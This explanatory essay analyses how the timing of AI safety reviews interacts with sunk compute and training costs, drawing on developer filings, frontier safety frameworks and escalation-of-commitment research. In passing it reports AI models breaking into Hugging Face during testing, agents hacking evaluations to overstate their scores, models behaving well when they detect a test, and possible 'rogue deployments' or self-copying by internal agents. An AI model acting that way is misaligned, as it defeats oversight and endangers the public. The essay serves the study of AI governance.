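# The Timing of Safety Review and Sunk Costs in AI Development

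## What is spent, and what is reviewed, at each stage of making a model

In a safety review, a developer's staff, sometimes with outside testers, examine whether an AI model could do serious harm, for instance by helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and whether the developer's safeguards are good enough for the work to continue. They can do this before training starts, while it runs, or after it has finished and the money has been spent. The main tests of a frontier model, one at or near the limit of what current systems can do, usually come towards the end.

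The worry about that timing is that a company may be less willing to act on a bad result once it has spent the money. A sunk cost is money, time or effort already spent that no later decision can recover. The standard textbook advice is to ignore sunk costs, since they are the same whatever one does next. Whether that advice applies to a review depends on what the developer has spent by then and what it could still save. Here, an early review is one that comes before the developer commits the main training spending, and a late review is one that comes after most or all of that spending.

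### Paying for compute before there is a model

Training takes so much computing power, or compute, that developers arrange it years ahead. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is a well-documented case because it had to disclose its contracts to investors before its 2026 share offering. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), the amended filing of 10 November listed $900.9 billion of purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September.

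Much of this takes the form of take-or-pay contracts, under which the customer pays a minimum whether or not it uses what it ordered. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts the minimums at $44.9 billion for Microsoft, $110 billion for Amazon and $121.3 billion for Google. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the original filing, under which Anthropic owes these sums "regardless of actual usage". Anthropic can leave any of the three agreements only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach, so a finding that the next model would be dangerous would not release it.

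Other contracts are easier to cancel. Anthropic has agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on capacity from SpaceX, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice after initial periods that end in January and March 2027. Zinner puts the spending at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all the capacity, so three months' notice would still cost some $9 billion. The monthly bill has grown quickly. In May 2026 it was $1.25 billion, as reported in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

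The minimum payments are not strictly sunk, because Anthropic pays only as suppliers deliver capacity. But they are almost sunk for the decision to stop or continue, because Anthropic owes the money even if it cancels a training run. It would still have the use of the machines, which it could turn over to another run or to paying customers. The loss from stopping is therefore the difference in value between the best use of that capacity and the next best. This could be small for one cancelled model and very large if a developer had to stop training frontier models altogether.

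The same reasoning applies to chips that a developer owns. Their cost is only partly sunk if the developer can recover some of it through reuse or resale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI spending, reports that SpaceX now rents to Anthropic and Google part of the data centres it built for its own AI work. Chips also have some resale value, and lenders accept them as collateral. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes a $34.5 billion loan, secured by the racks of chips, to buy Google-designed chips that Anthropic will lease for five years. The chip supplier Broadcom guarantees $30 billion of the debt, and if Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange for a sale of the racks. Investors asked for 8.5 per cent interest on the unguaranteed part, which is repaid last, against 5.75 per cent on most of the rest. They evidently thought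 the collateral and Anthropic's promise to pay were worth something, but much less than Broadcom's guarantee.

These contracts matter to the timing of review because they can commit money years before the capacity is available. According to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026), Anthropic's deals last between one and twenty years, and it has signed up for further capacity, at an estimated $125 billion to $150 billion, that starts only between 2028 and 2031. Investors lent about $15.2 billion for five data-centre sites before construction began. By the end of June 2026, Anthropic had signed some $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, compared with the $482 million it had spent on its own property and equipment in half a year, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026).

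So a review held the week before training begins, though it looks early to the training team, may come years after the company committed to paying for the data centre. When the company made that commitment, there was no model to test, so a reviewer could only have offered a forecast.

### Trial runs and the final run

Once a developer has compute, its researchers train many small models to find out which ideas work, generate synthetic training data, and train some models that the company will never release. The company then starts the final training run for the model it plans to sell.

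The experiments cost far more than the final training run they prepare for. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies. For OpenAI, they used an estimate for 2024 based on press reports. For the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, they took research spending from stock-market filings and estimated each released model's training cost from the number of calculations required.

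| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | about $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax (Q4 2024 to Q3 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai (H2 2024 to H1 2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |

On these figures, between three-quarters and nine-tenths of a year's research compute goes on something other than final runs. A year's experiments feed several models, including later ones, so the figures don't give the share of any one model's cost that is sunk when its final run begins. The data are also thin, covering only three companies with wide error bars, but they are clear enough to show that a developer has already used substantial compute by then. The chip-hours used on experiments are sunk, but a company that abandons one model can use what it learned for the next.

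Pretraining is the first and usually largest phase of the final run, in which the model learns from a huge body of data. The developer spends money at a steady rate throughout. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI pretrained and finished its GPT-4.5 model on a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips over 90 to 165 days, at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low figures give a total of about $130 million and the high ones about $1.2 billion. The actual cost very probably lies well within that range, since the estimate for all of OpenAI's final runs in that period is around $500 million. At $2 per chip-hour, the largest cluster costs $4.8 million a day, so halting a 165-day run halfway would free about $400 million of chip time, provided the company could cancel the rental or had other work for the chips.

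Estimates for more recent single runs are of the same order. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which charts Epoch AI's database up to July 2026, puts the most expensive run on record in the hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. An older Epoch AI study forecast runs of more than a billion dollars by 2027. It also split the cost of developing a model into hardware (47 to 67 per cent), research staff (29 to 49 per cent) and energy (2 to 6 per cent). Staff time is a sunk cost once worked, though the staff can move to another project.

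Total spending has risen much faster than the cost of one run. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, and the company has committed to roughly $50 billion of compute of all kinds in 2026. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at $433 million for all of 2023 and almost $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026 alone. About $5 billion of that quarter's cost was for short-term capacity, enough to turn a $974 million operating profit in the second quarter into a $567 million loss in the third (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

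A single final training run costs little compared with these sums. If past spending sways a developer's decision about one model, the relevant amount is probably some hundreds of millions of dollars. The hundreds of billions in contracts commit the company to building frontier models in general, and a review of one model hardly affects them.

Post-training follows and covers the phases that shape a pretrained model, including reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for succeeding at tasks. It used to take much less compute than pretraining. Epoch AI assumed that the extra training for OpenAI's first reasoning models took between 1 and 30 per cent of the compute used to train the underlying model. A developer that stops during post-training saves the cost of the rest and keeps a pretrained model that it can shape differently later. Changing the post-training is therefore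 easier than stopping the project altogether, and cheaper than altering the data and pretraining again.

### Using the model and selling it

Companies usually use a new model internally before they sell it. Internal use requires little new spending, but once it begins, stopping would mean losing a model that staff can use for their own research. Models can also do damage before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during safety testing.

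Once a model is released, the cost of serving it depends on how much customers use it. A company that withdraws the model can stop paying for that compute, unless the capacity is under a take-or-pay contract. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's bills are fixed for years, while many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. To meet its commitments, the company told investors, "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly". While a model is delayed, the company earns no revenue from it but must still pay these bills.

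Promises bind a company less strictly. It can miss an announced launch date without paying anything, but customers and partners will have planned around that date. Statements to shareholders about strategy are harder to take back. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's filing, the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Anthropic's core plan is to have AI improve AI, that it expects to lose to rivals if it fails at this, and that it would slow development only as part of an industry-wide effort. None of this is a sunk cost, because breaking a promise has future consequences that a rational manager would take into account.

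### Where the tests fall

Many developers now publish a frontier safety framework, a policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities they test for, when they test, and what they do if they find any. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine state how often the company will test, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment. Eight contain conditions for halting development, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that much of the wording leaves the choice to the company.

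In practice, safety review is spread less evenly across the stages than the policies suggest. The industry's own account is *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, whose members include the large developers. The table below lists the tests it describes alongside what a developer could still save by stopping.

| Stage | What stopping here still saves | Usual safety tests |
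|---|---|---|
| Contracting for compute | The whole bill, if nobody has signed | None, as no model exists |
| Trial runs | The final run and all that follows | Screening of planned runs; study of possible threats for those likely to bring a big jump |
| Pretraining | The rest of the run | Quick benchmark checks, at some developers |
| Post-training and internal use | Further shaping, launch and serving | The main assessment, and outside testing |
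| Release | Serving costs | Monitoring and repeat tests |

Safety testing is crowded near the end of development partly because a half-trained model may do badly on a test that the finished one would pass. The Frontier Model Forum notes that testers may learn little from a benchmark before a model has had any post-training. Some developers watch for sudden jumps during training on benchmarks that take little compute to run, but nobody can yet reliably infer a real-world ability from such a jump. Automated comparisons with older models take days. For a model near a danger threshold, the fuller assessment takes from a few days to a couple of weeks after testers receive the model, or longer if they find something. By comparison, a training run like GPT-4.5's lasted three to five months.

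Outside testers have less time than that, and it is shrinking. In July 2026 some of them told the news site Axios that they were getting days instead of weeks before a release (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*). They often share one connection to the model with other testers, under a cap on use, so they cannot run large tests in the time they have. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, attributed these limits to the fact that companies grant access voluntarily and testers have to stay on good terms with them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, has argued that release is no longer the barrier that matters, because a capable model with bad aims could do harm during training or internal tests. On that view, a review just before release comes after the danger has begun, as well as after the money has been spent.

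A developer that gets bad news after the final training run might still stop, just as it would have six months earlier. Late review would then waste money and expose people to some risk in the meantime, but it wouldn't change the decision. The timing could also change the decision itself, if news that would have stopped the project before training fails to stop it afterwards, even when the tests are equally good.

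## Why even a rational developer stops less readily after training

Even a developer that ignores sunk costs will accept more risk after a training run than before it. Before training, it will proceed only if it expects the model to be worth more than the cost of training plus the cost and risk of release. Once the model is trained, that money is spent whether or not the developer releases it, so the model's expected value only has to exceed the cost and risk of release.

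### How the threshold moves

Let V be the value of the finished model to the developer, C the cost of training it and K the remaining cost of release. Let p be the chance that the released model does serious harm, and L the loss the developer itself would then bear, through lawsuits, say, or lost customers. A developer that weighs expected gains against expected losses starts training only if

V − C − K − pL > 0

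but releases a finished model if

V − K − pL > 0.

Suppose V = 3, C = 1, K = 0.2 and L = 10, all in billions of dollars. These are round numbers for illustration, and the training cost, C, is somewhat above estimates for the most expensive runs so far. Before training, the project is worth 1.8 − 10p, so the developer goes ahead if p is below 18 per cent. After training, release is worth 2.8 − 10p, so the developer goes ahead if p is below 28 per cent. The stopping threshold, meaning the level of estimated risk above which the developer would halt, therefore rises by ten percentage points. It rises gradually as the developer spends the training money.

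Suppose the safety team puts the risk at 23 per cent. If the executives hear this before training, they expect to lose $0.5 billion by going ahead, so they cancel the project. If they hear it after training, they release the model, because stopping would leave them $1 billion down and releasing would leave them only $0.5 billion down on average.

This developer does not commit the sunk-cost fallacy, the mistake of letting past spending sway a decision. It ignores what it has already spent, as textbooks advise, and its threshold is higher because C no longer enters the calculation. A company swayed by past spending would accept a risk above 28 per cent. A release at an estimated risk of 25 per cent is therefore no evidence of the fallacy, though one at 35 per cent might be. Even that release could have a rational explanation. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, argue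 that people often have good reason to respond to past spending, because it carries information, affects their reputation or leaves them short of money and time.

In percentage points, the rise equals C divided by L. If training cost $0.5 billion, the threshold would rise only from 23 to 28 per cent. The effect matters most for projects that were barely worth starting. With V at 1.5 and training again costing $1 billion, the developer would accept a risk of up to 3 per cent before training and up to 13 per cent afterwards.

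Promises to customers raise the later threshold further. If missing an announced launch would cost the company $0.5 billion, it would release the model at any risk below 33 per cent. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) advises developers not to commit firmly to releasing a particular model on a particular date. It also suggests having other useful work ready for the machines that a paused run would free.

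A developer usually has options between releasing a model and scrapping it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026) treats release as a question of when and to whom, and in its calculations a hold of intermediate length is best only if the cost of delay falls within a certain range. Under all of these options, the training cost has already been spent.

### When people can see the higher threshold coming

Dewatripont and Maskin (1995) describe a similar problem in bank lending in *Credit and Efficiency in Centralized and Decentralized Economies*. A bank can't tell good projects from poor ones when it first lends. A good project takes one unit of capital and finishes in one period. A poor one needs a second unit and a second period, and even then brings in less than the two units it used, say 1.5. The bank would never have lent two units to get 1.5 back, but once the first unit is gone, it makes sense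 to lend one more to get 1.5 back. The entrepreneur knows from the start that her project is poor, but she applies because she expects the second loan. She would not apply if the bank could commit to refusing it.

A research team in an AI company might be in a similar position, since it may know more than the executives about how a planned model is likely to turn out. If it expects them to accept a 28 per cent risk next year, it has less reason to mention a 23 per cent risk today. Teams may not actually hold back for this reason, but the incentive exists even when no one is making a mistake. The psychologists Arkes and Blumer quote a nuclear industry executive who planned on something similar: with the steel and concrete in the ground, "no one in their right mind will stop us". They call this reasoning irrational, but on Dewatripont and Maskin's account it need not be if the finished plant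 is worth more than the cost of finishing it.

In their model, the solution is to divide the capital among several lenders, so that the first bank has to bring in a second. Because the first bank must then share the proceeds, it puts less effort into monitoring the project, which makes a poor project worth less and refinancing it unprofitable. However, small lenders also turn away projects that are slow but very profitable. Dewatripont and Roland (2000), surveying work on the refinancing of loss-making firms, describe the problem as pervasive in market economies as well as planned ones.

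An AI developer that bound itself to the 18 per cent threshold would also lose out in some cases, because it would have to scrap some finished models that were worth releasing on its own figures. The benefit would come earlier, because the commitment would deter people from proposing risky projects.

### When most of the loss falls on other people

The developer's threshold reflects only the developer's loss. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives reasons to expect the total loss to be larger: many harms from AI fall on third parties, and companies have less incentive to prevent harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) considers the extreme case, in which the firms that build products on an AI model bear all the losses from accidents and the provider bears none, because responsibility is hard to assign. The provider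 still has some reason to invest in safety, because those firms will pay for it. But if L is zero and V is fixed, no level of risk would stop the provider from releasing the model.

Suppose that serious harm would cost society $50 billion, including $10 billion to the developer, and that the model's benefit to society equals its value to the developer.

| Loss counted | Highest acceptable risk before training | Highest acceptable risk after training |
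|---|---|---|
| The developer's, $10 billion | 18% | 28% |
| Everyone's, $50 billion | 3.6% | 5.6% |

Society's threshold also rises after training, because society can't recover the money any more than the company can. A 
developer acting in the public interest would therefore be right to release a trained model at a somewhat higher risk than it would have accepted before paying for the training. The problem is that the range of risks at which the actual developer goes ahead against the public interest widens, from about 14 percentage points to about 22.

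The project with a 23 per cent risk is one that the developer would release only after training. Releasing it brings the developer an expected $0.5 billion and costs other people an expected $9.2 billion. Before training, the developer would have cancelled the project to save its own $1 billion, which would incidentally have protected other people.

The benefit to society could easily be larger than V, because customers often gain more from a product than they pay for it. Both of society's thresholds would then be higher. Liability law could also close the gap by lowering the developer's thresholds, which would fall to 3.6 and 5.6 per cent if the developer had to bear the full $50 billion. The developer would still accept over 50 per cent more risk after training than before.

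### What late review knows

The analysis so far has held p constant, which makes early review look better than it is, because a developer can learn far more about a model it has trained than about one it is planning.

Suppose that before training, the developer knows only that the model has a 0.7 chance of being harmless and a 0.3 chance of being certain to cause the loss if released. With no later review, training is worth 3 − 1 − 0.2 − 0.3 × 10, or −$1.2 billion, so the developer should not start.

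Now add a late review that always tells the two cases apart and that managers always obey. The developer pays $1 billion for training, releases the model in the harmless case for a gain of $2.8 billion, and otherwise scraps it:

−1 + 0.7 × 2.8 = +0.96.

The same project is now worth almost a billion dollars. An early reviewer who turned down everything above 18 per cent would have lost that value, and in seven cases out of ten would have blocked a harmless model. Nobody can offer a perfect review before training, but it would raise the project's value to $1.26 billion, because the developer would never pay to train a model it had to scrap. The developer loses the $0.3 billion difference by finding out late, provided that it acts on what it finds.

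That proviso matters a good deal. An override is a decision to go ahead although the review found a reason to stop. Let q be the chance that managers override a finding of danger. Each time they do, the developer gains $2.8 billion from the release and loses $10 billion from the harm, so training is worth

0.96 − 0.3 × 7.2 × q = 0.96 − 2.16q.

This reaches zero when q is about 44 per cent, so late review would be worth having for the developer even if managers ignored two warnings in five. But with a total loss of $50 billion, each override costs society $47.2 billion net, and the project stops being worthwhile for society once q passes about 7 per cent.

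A developer that trusted a perfect test would never override it, because doing so loses $7.2 billion. A q above zero therefore needs another explanation. Past spending may sway the managers' judgement, or they may gain personally from a launch while shareholders bear the loss. Another possibility is that L is small. If the company expected to bear less than $2.8 billion of the harm, it would gain by releasing a model it knew to be dangerous, and q would be 100 per cent.

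Most defensible overrides would come from imperfect tests. Suppose a different model has a prior risk of 10 per cent, and the test catches 80 per cent of dangerous models but also raises an alarm on 30 per cent of harmless ones. After an alarm, the chance that the model is dangerous is 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.27), or 23 per cent. This is between the two thresholds, so the developer would have stopped if it had got this result before training, but now has a sound reason, on its own figures, to overrule its reviewers. An outsider would find it hard to tell this from bad faith.

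Test errors also reduce the value of the original project. A missed danger costs the developer as much as an override does, and a false alarm makes it give up a good product. If the test is wrong one time in five in each direction, and managers always obey it, training is worth $0.14 billion instead of $0.96 billion. The break-even override rate then falls from 44 per cent to about 10 per cent.

Real tests certainly make errors, though nobody can put a single number on them. Shevlane and colleagues list several causes: testers may not think of the way in which a model could do harm, a model may have abilities that researchers discover only months later, and a model that can tell it is under test may behave well for the occasion. Errors in the other direction occur too. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes apparently successful runs on long tasks in which the AI agent had in fact hacked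 the evaluation or cheated in some other way, so that its score overstated its ability at the task. (It also showed an ability to hack evaluations, which is hardly reassuring.)

The example also assumes that a dangerous model must be discarded, which makes late review look less valuable. Shevlane and colleagues instead recommend that a developer study what went wrong, change the training methods or train a weaker model. Suppose that $1 billion of further work would make the dangerous model safe. Training would then be worth $1.5 billion, provided the review was perfect and the managers obeyed it. They would also have less reason to override a finding of danger, since it would no longer mean losing the product.

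### The Collingridge dilemma

*The Social Control of Technology* (Collingridge, 1980) described a conflict between acting early and knowing enough, now known as the Collingridge dilemma. While a technology is young, people can control it easily but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (Collingridge, quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

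Collingridge illustrated his dilemma with the car. In Croy's retelling (*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, 1996), the design and use of cars would have been easy to change in 1908, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Today everyone can see these effects, but change is very hard. Writers on AI still use the dilemma when they ask when governments should act, as *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026) does.

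Collingridge's argument applies only partly to a single training run. He holds that a technology is hard to control late because other technologies come to depend on it. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that groups form around a technology and have an interest in its continuing. A finished but unreleased model has few dependent technologies or interested groups. The developer can't recover the money spent on training, but customers have not yet built their businesses on the product. By Collingridge's standards, a review at the end of training is still fairly early.

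A decision made after training is also still poorly informed. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, argue that testing what a model can do is not enough to show whether it will cause harm, because harm depends on who uses it, for what and in what setting. For instance, a test may find that a model often gets facts wrong, but whether it misleads people depends partly on how the product presents its answers. Some of the evidence appears only once the model is in use, when withdrawing it has become harder.

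*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge did not think the dilemma hopeless. He considered prediction futile and advised making decisions that are easy to correct, where people find a mistake quickly and can undo it at little expense. Genus and Stirling list related advice from his work, including keeping several technical options open. They add that many small units leave more flexibility than a few very large ones that rely on specialised, capital-intensive infrastructure. Frontier AI has moved towards large, capital-intensive infrastructure, with data centres under contract for up to twenty years.

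Croy objects that this advice requires the predictions that Collingridge gave up on. Flexibility costs money, and without some idea of how likely and how bad the mistakes will be, nobody can say how much to spend on it. When time is short, a less flexible course may even be more sensible. Croy's own answer is that ignorance comes in degrees. Few people in 1908 could have foreseen the effects of the car, but by 1990 people could predict a good deal about the effects of the electric car. Croy seems right, and the point applies to AI too, because a new frontier model usually resembles its predecessor far more than the first car resembled anything before it.

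How much knowledge is worth waiting for depends on how the harm would unfold. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) compares AI with a pandemic, in which lockdowns and border closures do the most good before anyone has full information and may do little once the disease has spread. If harm from a model could spread like that, a review delayed to gather more information might come too late to help.

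### Harm that doesn't wait for release

The example in which late review earned $0.96 billion assumed that a dangerous model does no damage until the developer releases it. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) disputes this. METR argues that testing before release suits cars, toys and medical devices because they mainly endanger the customer, whereas a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Spies or criminals could steal it, and staff could misuse it in secret. Like Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, METR also worries about models with bad aims, which could sabotage research or copy themselves to outside computers.

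METR regards training as "much less reversible" than use. If a company shuts down public access to a model or stops using it internally, the risk from that use ends. But once the model exists, someone can steal its weights, the numbers that make it up, even if the company never trains or runs it again. The company could delete the weights, though METR doesn't discuss this option in its argument. Deletion would remove the risk of later theft, but it would also destroy a model worth $2.8 billion in the example, which the company might still hope to make safe.

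This changes the stopping threshold as well. Suppose a finished model carries a 5 per cent chance of serious harm even if the developer never releases it. Before training, a rational developer would count that risk in full. Once the model exists, stopping can't remove the risk, so the developer leaves it out of the decision, just as it leaves out the training cost. It would now release at a total risk of up to 33 per cent instead of 28.

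Events since then have made METR's argument more concrete. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that developers use models internally for weeks or months before releasing them. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking ability, for at least six weeks before announcing it. Axios reported in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) that a research model OpenAI had never released was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in.

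Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR concluded that agents inside the companies could plausibly have started a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it robust against serious efforts to shut it down. METR expected a robust rogue deployment to become more plausible within months. The companies could redact what they had shared or withdraw without explanation, so the findings may be more favorable to them than those of a compulsory inspection.

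Even a modest risk of this kind would undo the case for waiting. In the earlier project, with a 30 per cent chance of danger and a perfect review at the end whose verdict is obeyed, training would be worth nothing to the developer if a dangerous model had a 32 per cent chance of doing its harm before the reviewers could stop it. For society, with $50 billion at stake, a 6.4 per cent chance would be enough to make training worthless.

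METR considers tests before release necessary but insufficient. It also asks companies to forecast what a model will be able to do before training it, to avoid building models that their safeguards can't handle, and at the very least to test for dangerous abilities before many staff start using a model. But one company, whose framework Stelling and colleagues reviewed, promises to repeat evaluations "as a frontier AI nears or completes training", when the model may already be worth stealing. METR now favours assessing a whole company at regular intervals, whether or not it is about to release anything.

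## How past spending sways people and organisations

A rational developer accepts more risk after training because it has less left to pay. Psychologists have asked whether people go further than this and put more into a failing project because of what they have already put in, which is called escalation of commitment. If managers at AI companies do this, they will sometimes release models that are too risky even by the higher threshold a rational developer would use after training.

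### Theatre tickets and an unfinished aircraft

In 1982, Arkes and Blumer tested whether past spending sways people at Ohio University's theatre. They randomly charged the first 60 people to buy season tickets either the full price of $15 or a discounted price of $13 or $8. Everyone got the same tickets, so the price should not have affected how often they went. Over the first five plays, however, people who had paid full price used 4.1 tickets on average, while both discount groups used about 3.3. Over the last five plays, the groups did not differ significantly.

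This famous result is rather fragile. Each group ended up with fewer than 20 people, and price had no significant effect in an overall comparison. The gap in the first half of the season is significant only because Arkes and Blumer had predicted its direction and so used a more lenient, one-sided test.

Their questionnaire about an aircraft produced a much larger effect. Students imagined running a company that had completed 90 per cent of a $10 million project to build a plane invisible to radar, when a rival began selling a faster and more economical one. Of 48 students, 41 would have spent the last $1 million to finish the project. Another 60 students considered whether to spend $1 million to start such a project, and only 10 were in favour.

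Part of that difference could be rational. In the first version, $1 million completes a $10 million plane, and in the second it buys a $1 million plane, which may well be worse. Arkes and Blumer saw this problem and asked another group about spending $10 million on a new plane. Again 10 of 60 said yes, but this group was asked to spend ten times as much new money. No two versions offered the same plane for the same remaining cost and differed only in past spending.

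Students also estimated the plane's chance of financial success. Those who had already paid for most of it gave an average of 41 per cent, and those who had paid nothing gave 34. If past spending lowered executives' estimates of risk by the same seven percentage points, they would judge a model with a 33 per cent risk to have a 26 per cent risk. That is below the developer's 28 per cent threshold after training in the earlier example, so they would release the model without ever deciding to accept more risk. This is only an illustration, because the students were judging sales rather than safety, and the more expensive plane may really have had better prospects.

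The aircraft question combines the money spent with the share of the work done. Conlon and Garland (1993), in *The Role of Project Completion Information in Resource Allocation Decisions*, varied the two independently, so that a project could be expensive and barely begun, or cheap and almost finished. People were much keener to continue when a project was closer to completion, while the amount spent made little difference. Researchers call this the completion effect. Some of it is rational, because a project near its end usually needs less money to finish, but people may also want to finish what they have started.

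During a training run, the money spent and the work done rise together, so both make it harder to stop at a late review. Which has the stronger effect matters because, if people mainly dislike stopping near the end, they would find a cheap model almost as hard to abandon as an expensive one, and cheaper training would not make late review any safer.

### How strong the effect is, and how often it replicates

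Roth, Robbert and Straus (2014), in *On the sunk-cost effect in economic decision-making*, combined 100 samples from studies that varied how much money people had already spent. For decisions about whether to invest more in an unfinished project, they found a standardised effect of 0.44, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.27 to 0.62. A standardised effect is the gap between two groups' averages divided by the spread of answers within the groups. With an effect of 0.44, if one person were picked at random from each group, the one with more past spending would be keener to continue about 62 times in 100, compared with 50 if past spending had no effect. The aircraft question, the best-known example, has an effect of about 1.9, which is far larger than the average.

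Even the 0.44 probably overstates the effect of money alone. Roth and colleagues warn that many of the studies measured a net effect, which may include other influences such as nearness to completion. The results also varied widely between samples. The effect was larger when a long time passed between the first investment and the later one, which would matter for training runs that last months. But by then people may also have put in more time and effort, and the data could not separate these from the money.

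*Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*, a meta-analysis of escalation by Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012), covers many causes besides past spending. One is the wish to justify an earlier decision, which the organisational psychologist Barry Staw studied in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), the experiment that started this field. Business students played an executive who chose one of two product lines for extra funding, saw five years of results, and then divided another $20 million between the two. Some instead read that another person had made the first choice. Students gave far more to a failing line when they had chosen it themselves.

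Later researchers have had trouble reproducing this. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers (2021), in *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection*, gave Staw's scenario to 365 Polish speakers, a sample about 50 per cent larger than his. Their participants put more money into whichever product line looked more promising. The sample size gave the study an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of 0.26, well below the average that Roth and colleagues found. However, Białek and colleagues did not ask participants to briefly justify their first choice in writing, as Staw's students had done. That could matter, because people who have defended a choice have more to lose by dropping it, and executives regularly defend their plans to boards and investors.

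*Knee-deep in the big muddy*, an entry in FORRT's public record of replications, lists this failure alongside one mixed result from 2022. The preregistered study *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw. Personal responsibility may well make people escalate their commitment under some conditions, but nobody has identified those conditions.

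### Losses, waste and reputation

Arkes and Blumer explained their results with prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 account of how people value gains and losses. On this account, losses hurt more than equal gains please, and each further loss hurts less than the one before. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a gain of x million dollars feels like √x and a loss of x million feels like −2√x. A manager who has lost $10 million can pay another $1 million for an 8 per cent chance of getting $10 million back. On average, this bet loses $200,000. If she stops, her loss feels like

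−2√10 = −6.32.

If she pays, she will be $11 million down with a probability of 92 per cent and $1 million down otherwise, which feels like

0.92 × (−2√11) + 0.08 × (−2√1) = −6.26.

So she takes the bet, because losing another $1 million hardly hurts when she is already down $10 million. A newcomer starting from zero would refuse it, because its value to him would be 0.92 × (−2) + 0.08 × √9, or −1.6. The manager goes wrong only because she still treats the first $10 million as a loss she might undo.

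Arkes and Blumer thought that people also want to avoid looking wasteful. In another of their questionnaires, the owner of a printing company could buy a bankrupt competitor's press for $10,000. It was 50 per cent faster than the owner's current press and cost about half as much to run. Of the students who imagined having just spent $200,000 on delivery trucks, 77 per cent would have bought it, compared with 53 per cent of those who imagined having just spent the money on their current press. For the second group, buying another press would have made the first look like a mistake. *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, a replication of later work by Arkes, reproduced two of three studies. In one of these, participants rated avoiding waste as the most important reason for their choice.

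Other people's opinions add to this inside an organisation. Umphres (2020) ran four experiments and a replication in which a total of 2,754 American adults judged decision-makers who were choosing whether to continue. After a prior investment, participants rated those who continued as more competent, warm and confident than those who stopped. With no prior investment, they rated those who stopped more highly. The pattern held when real money was at stake. A manager who knows that sunk costs are irrelevant may therefore still benefit personally from acting as if they mattered.

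Politicians evidently expect the public to think this way. Arkes and Blumer quote Senator Denton, who said in 1981 that ending a waterway project after $1.1 billion of spending would be an "unconscionable mishandling of taxpayers' dollars". They concede that he and his allies may have had other motives for supporting the project, but he defended it in public with a sunk-cost argument, presumably because he thought it would persuade people.

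A promised launch date could have a similar effect. A company can quietly drop a model it hasn't announced, but once it has announced one, the executives who made the promise have to explain publicly why they are stopping. Disappointing customers does harm the company, and a rational decision would take that into account, but the executives may also count their own embarrassment as harm to the company.

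### Bankers and their bad loans

The best field evidence on how past spending sways organisations comes from banking. When a bank manager admits that a borrower is unlikely to repay, the bank has to set money aside for the loss and may later write off the loan. The admission also reveals that someone lent badly. *Escalation at the Credit Window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) followed 132 California banks over nine years and found that banks set aside more for losses and wrote off more bad loans when their senior managers had changed. It found no such pattern for changes on the board of directors.

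Staw and his co-authors read this as escalation, in which managers who had made the loans were reluctant to give up on them, while their successors were not. Another possible explanation is that a new manager gains by writing off loans early, because the predecessor takes the blame and later results look better in comparison. A bank in trouble is also more likely both to replace its managers and to have bad loans. The study can't show what the managers were thinking, but it does suggest that people who made a commitment are slower to declare it a failure than people who didn't, whether from wishful thinking or self-protection.

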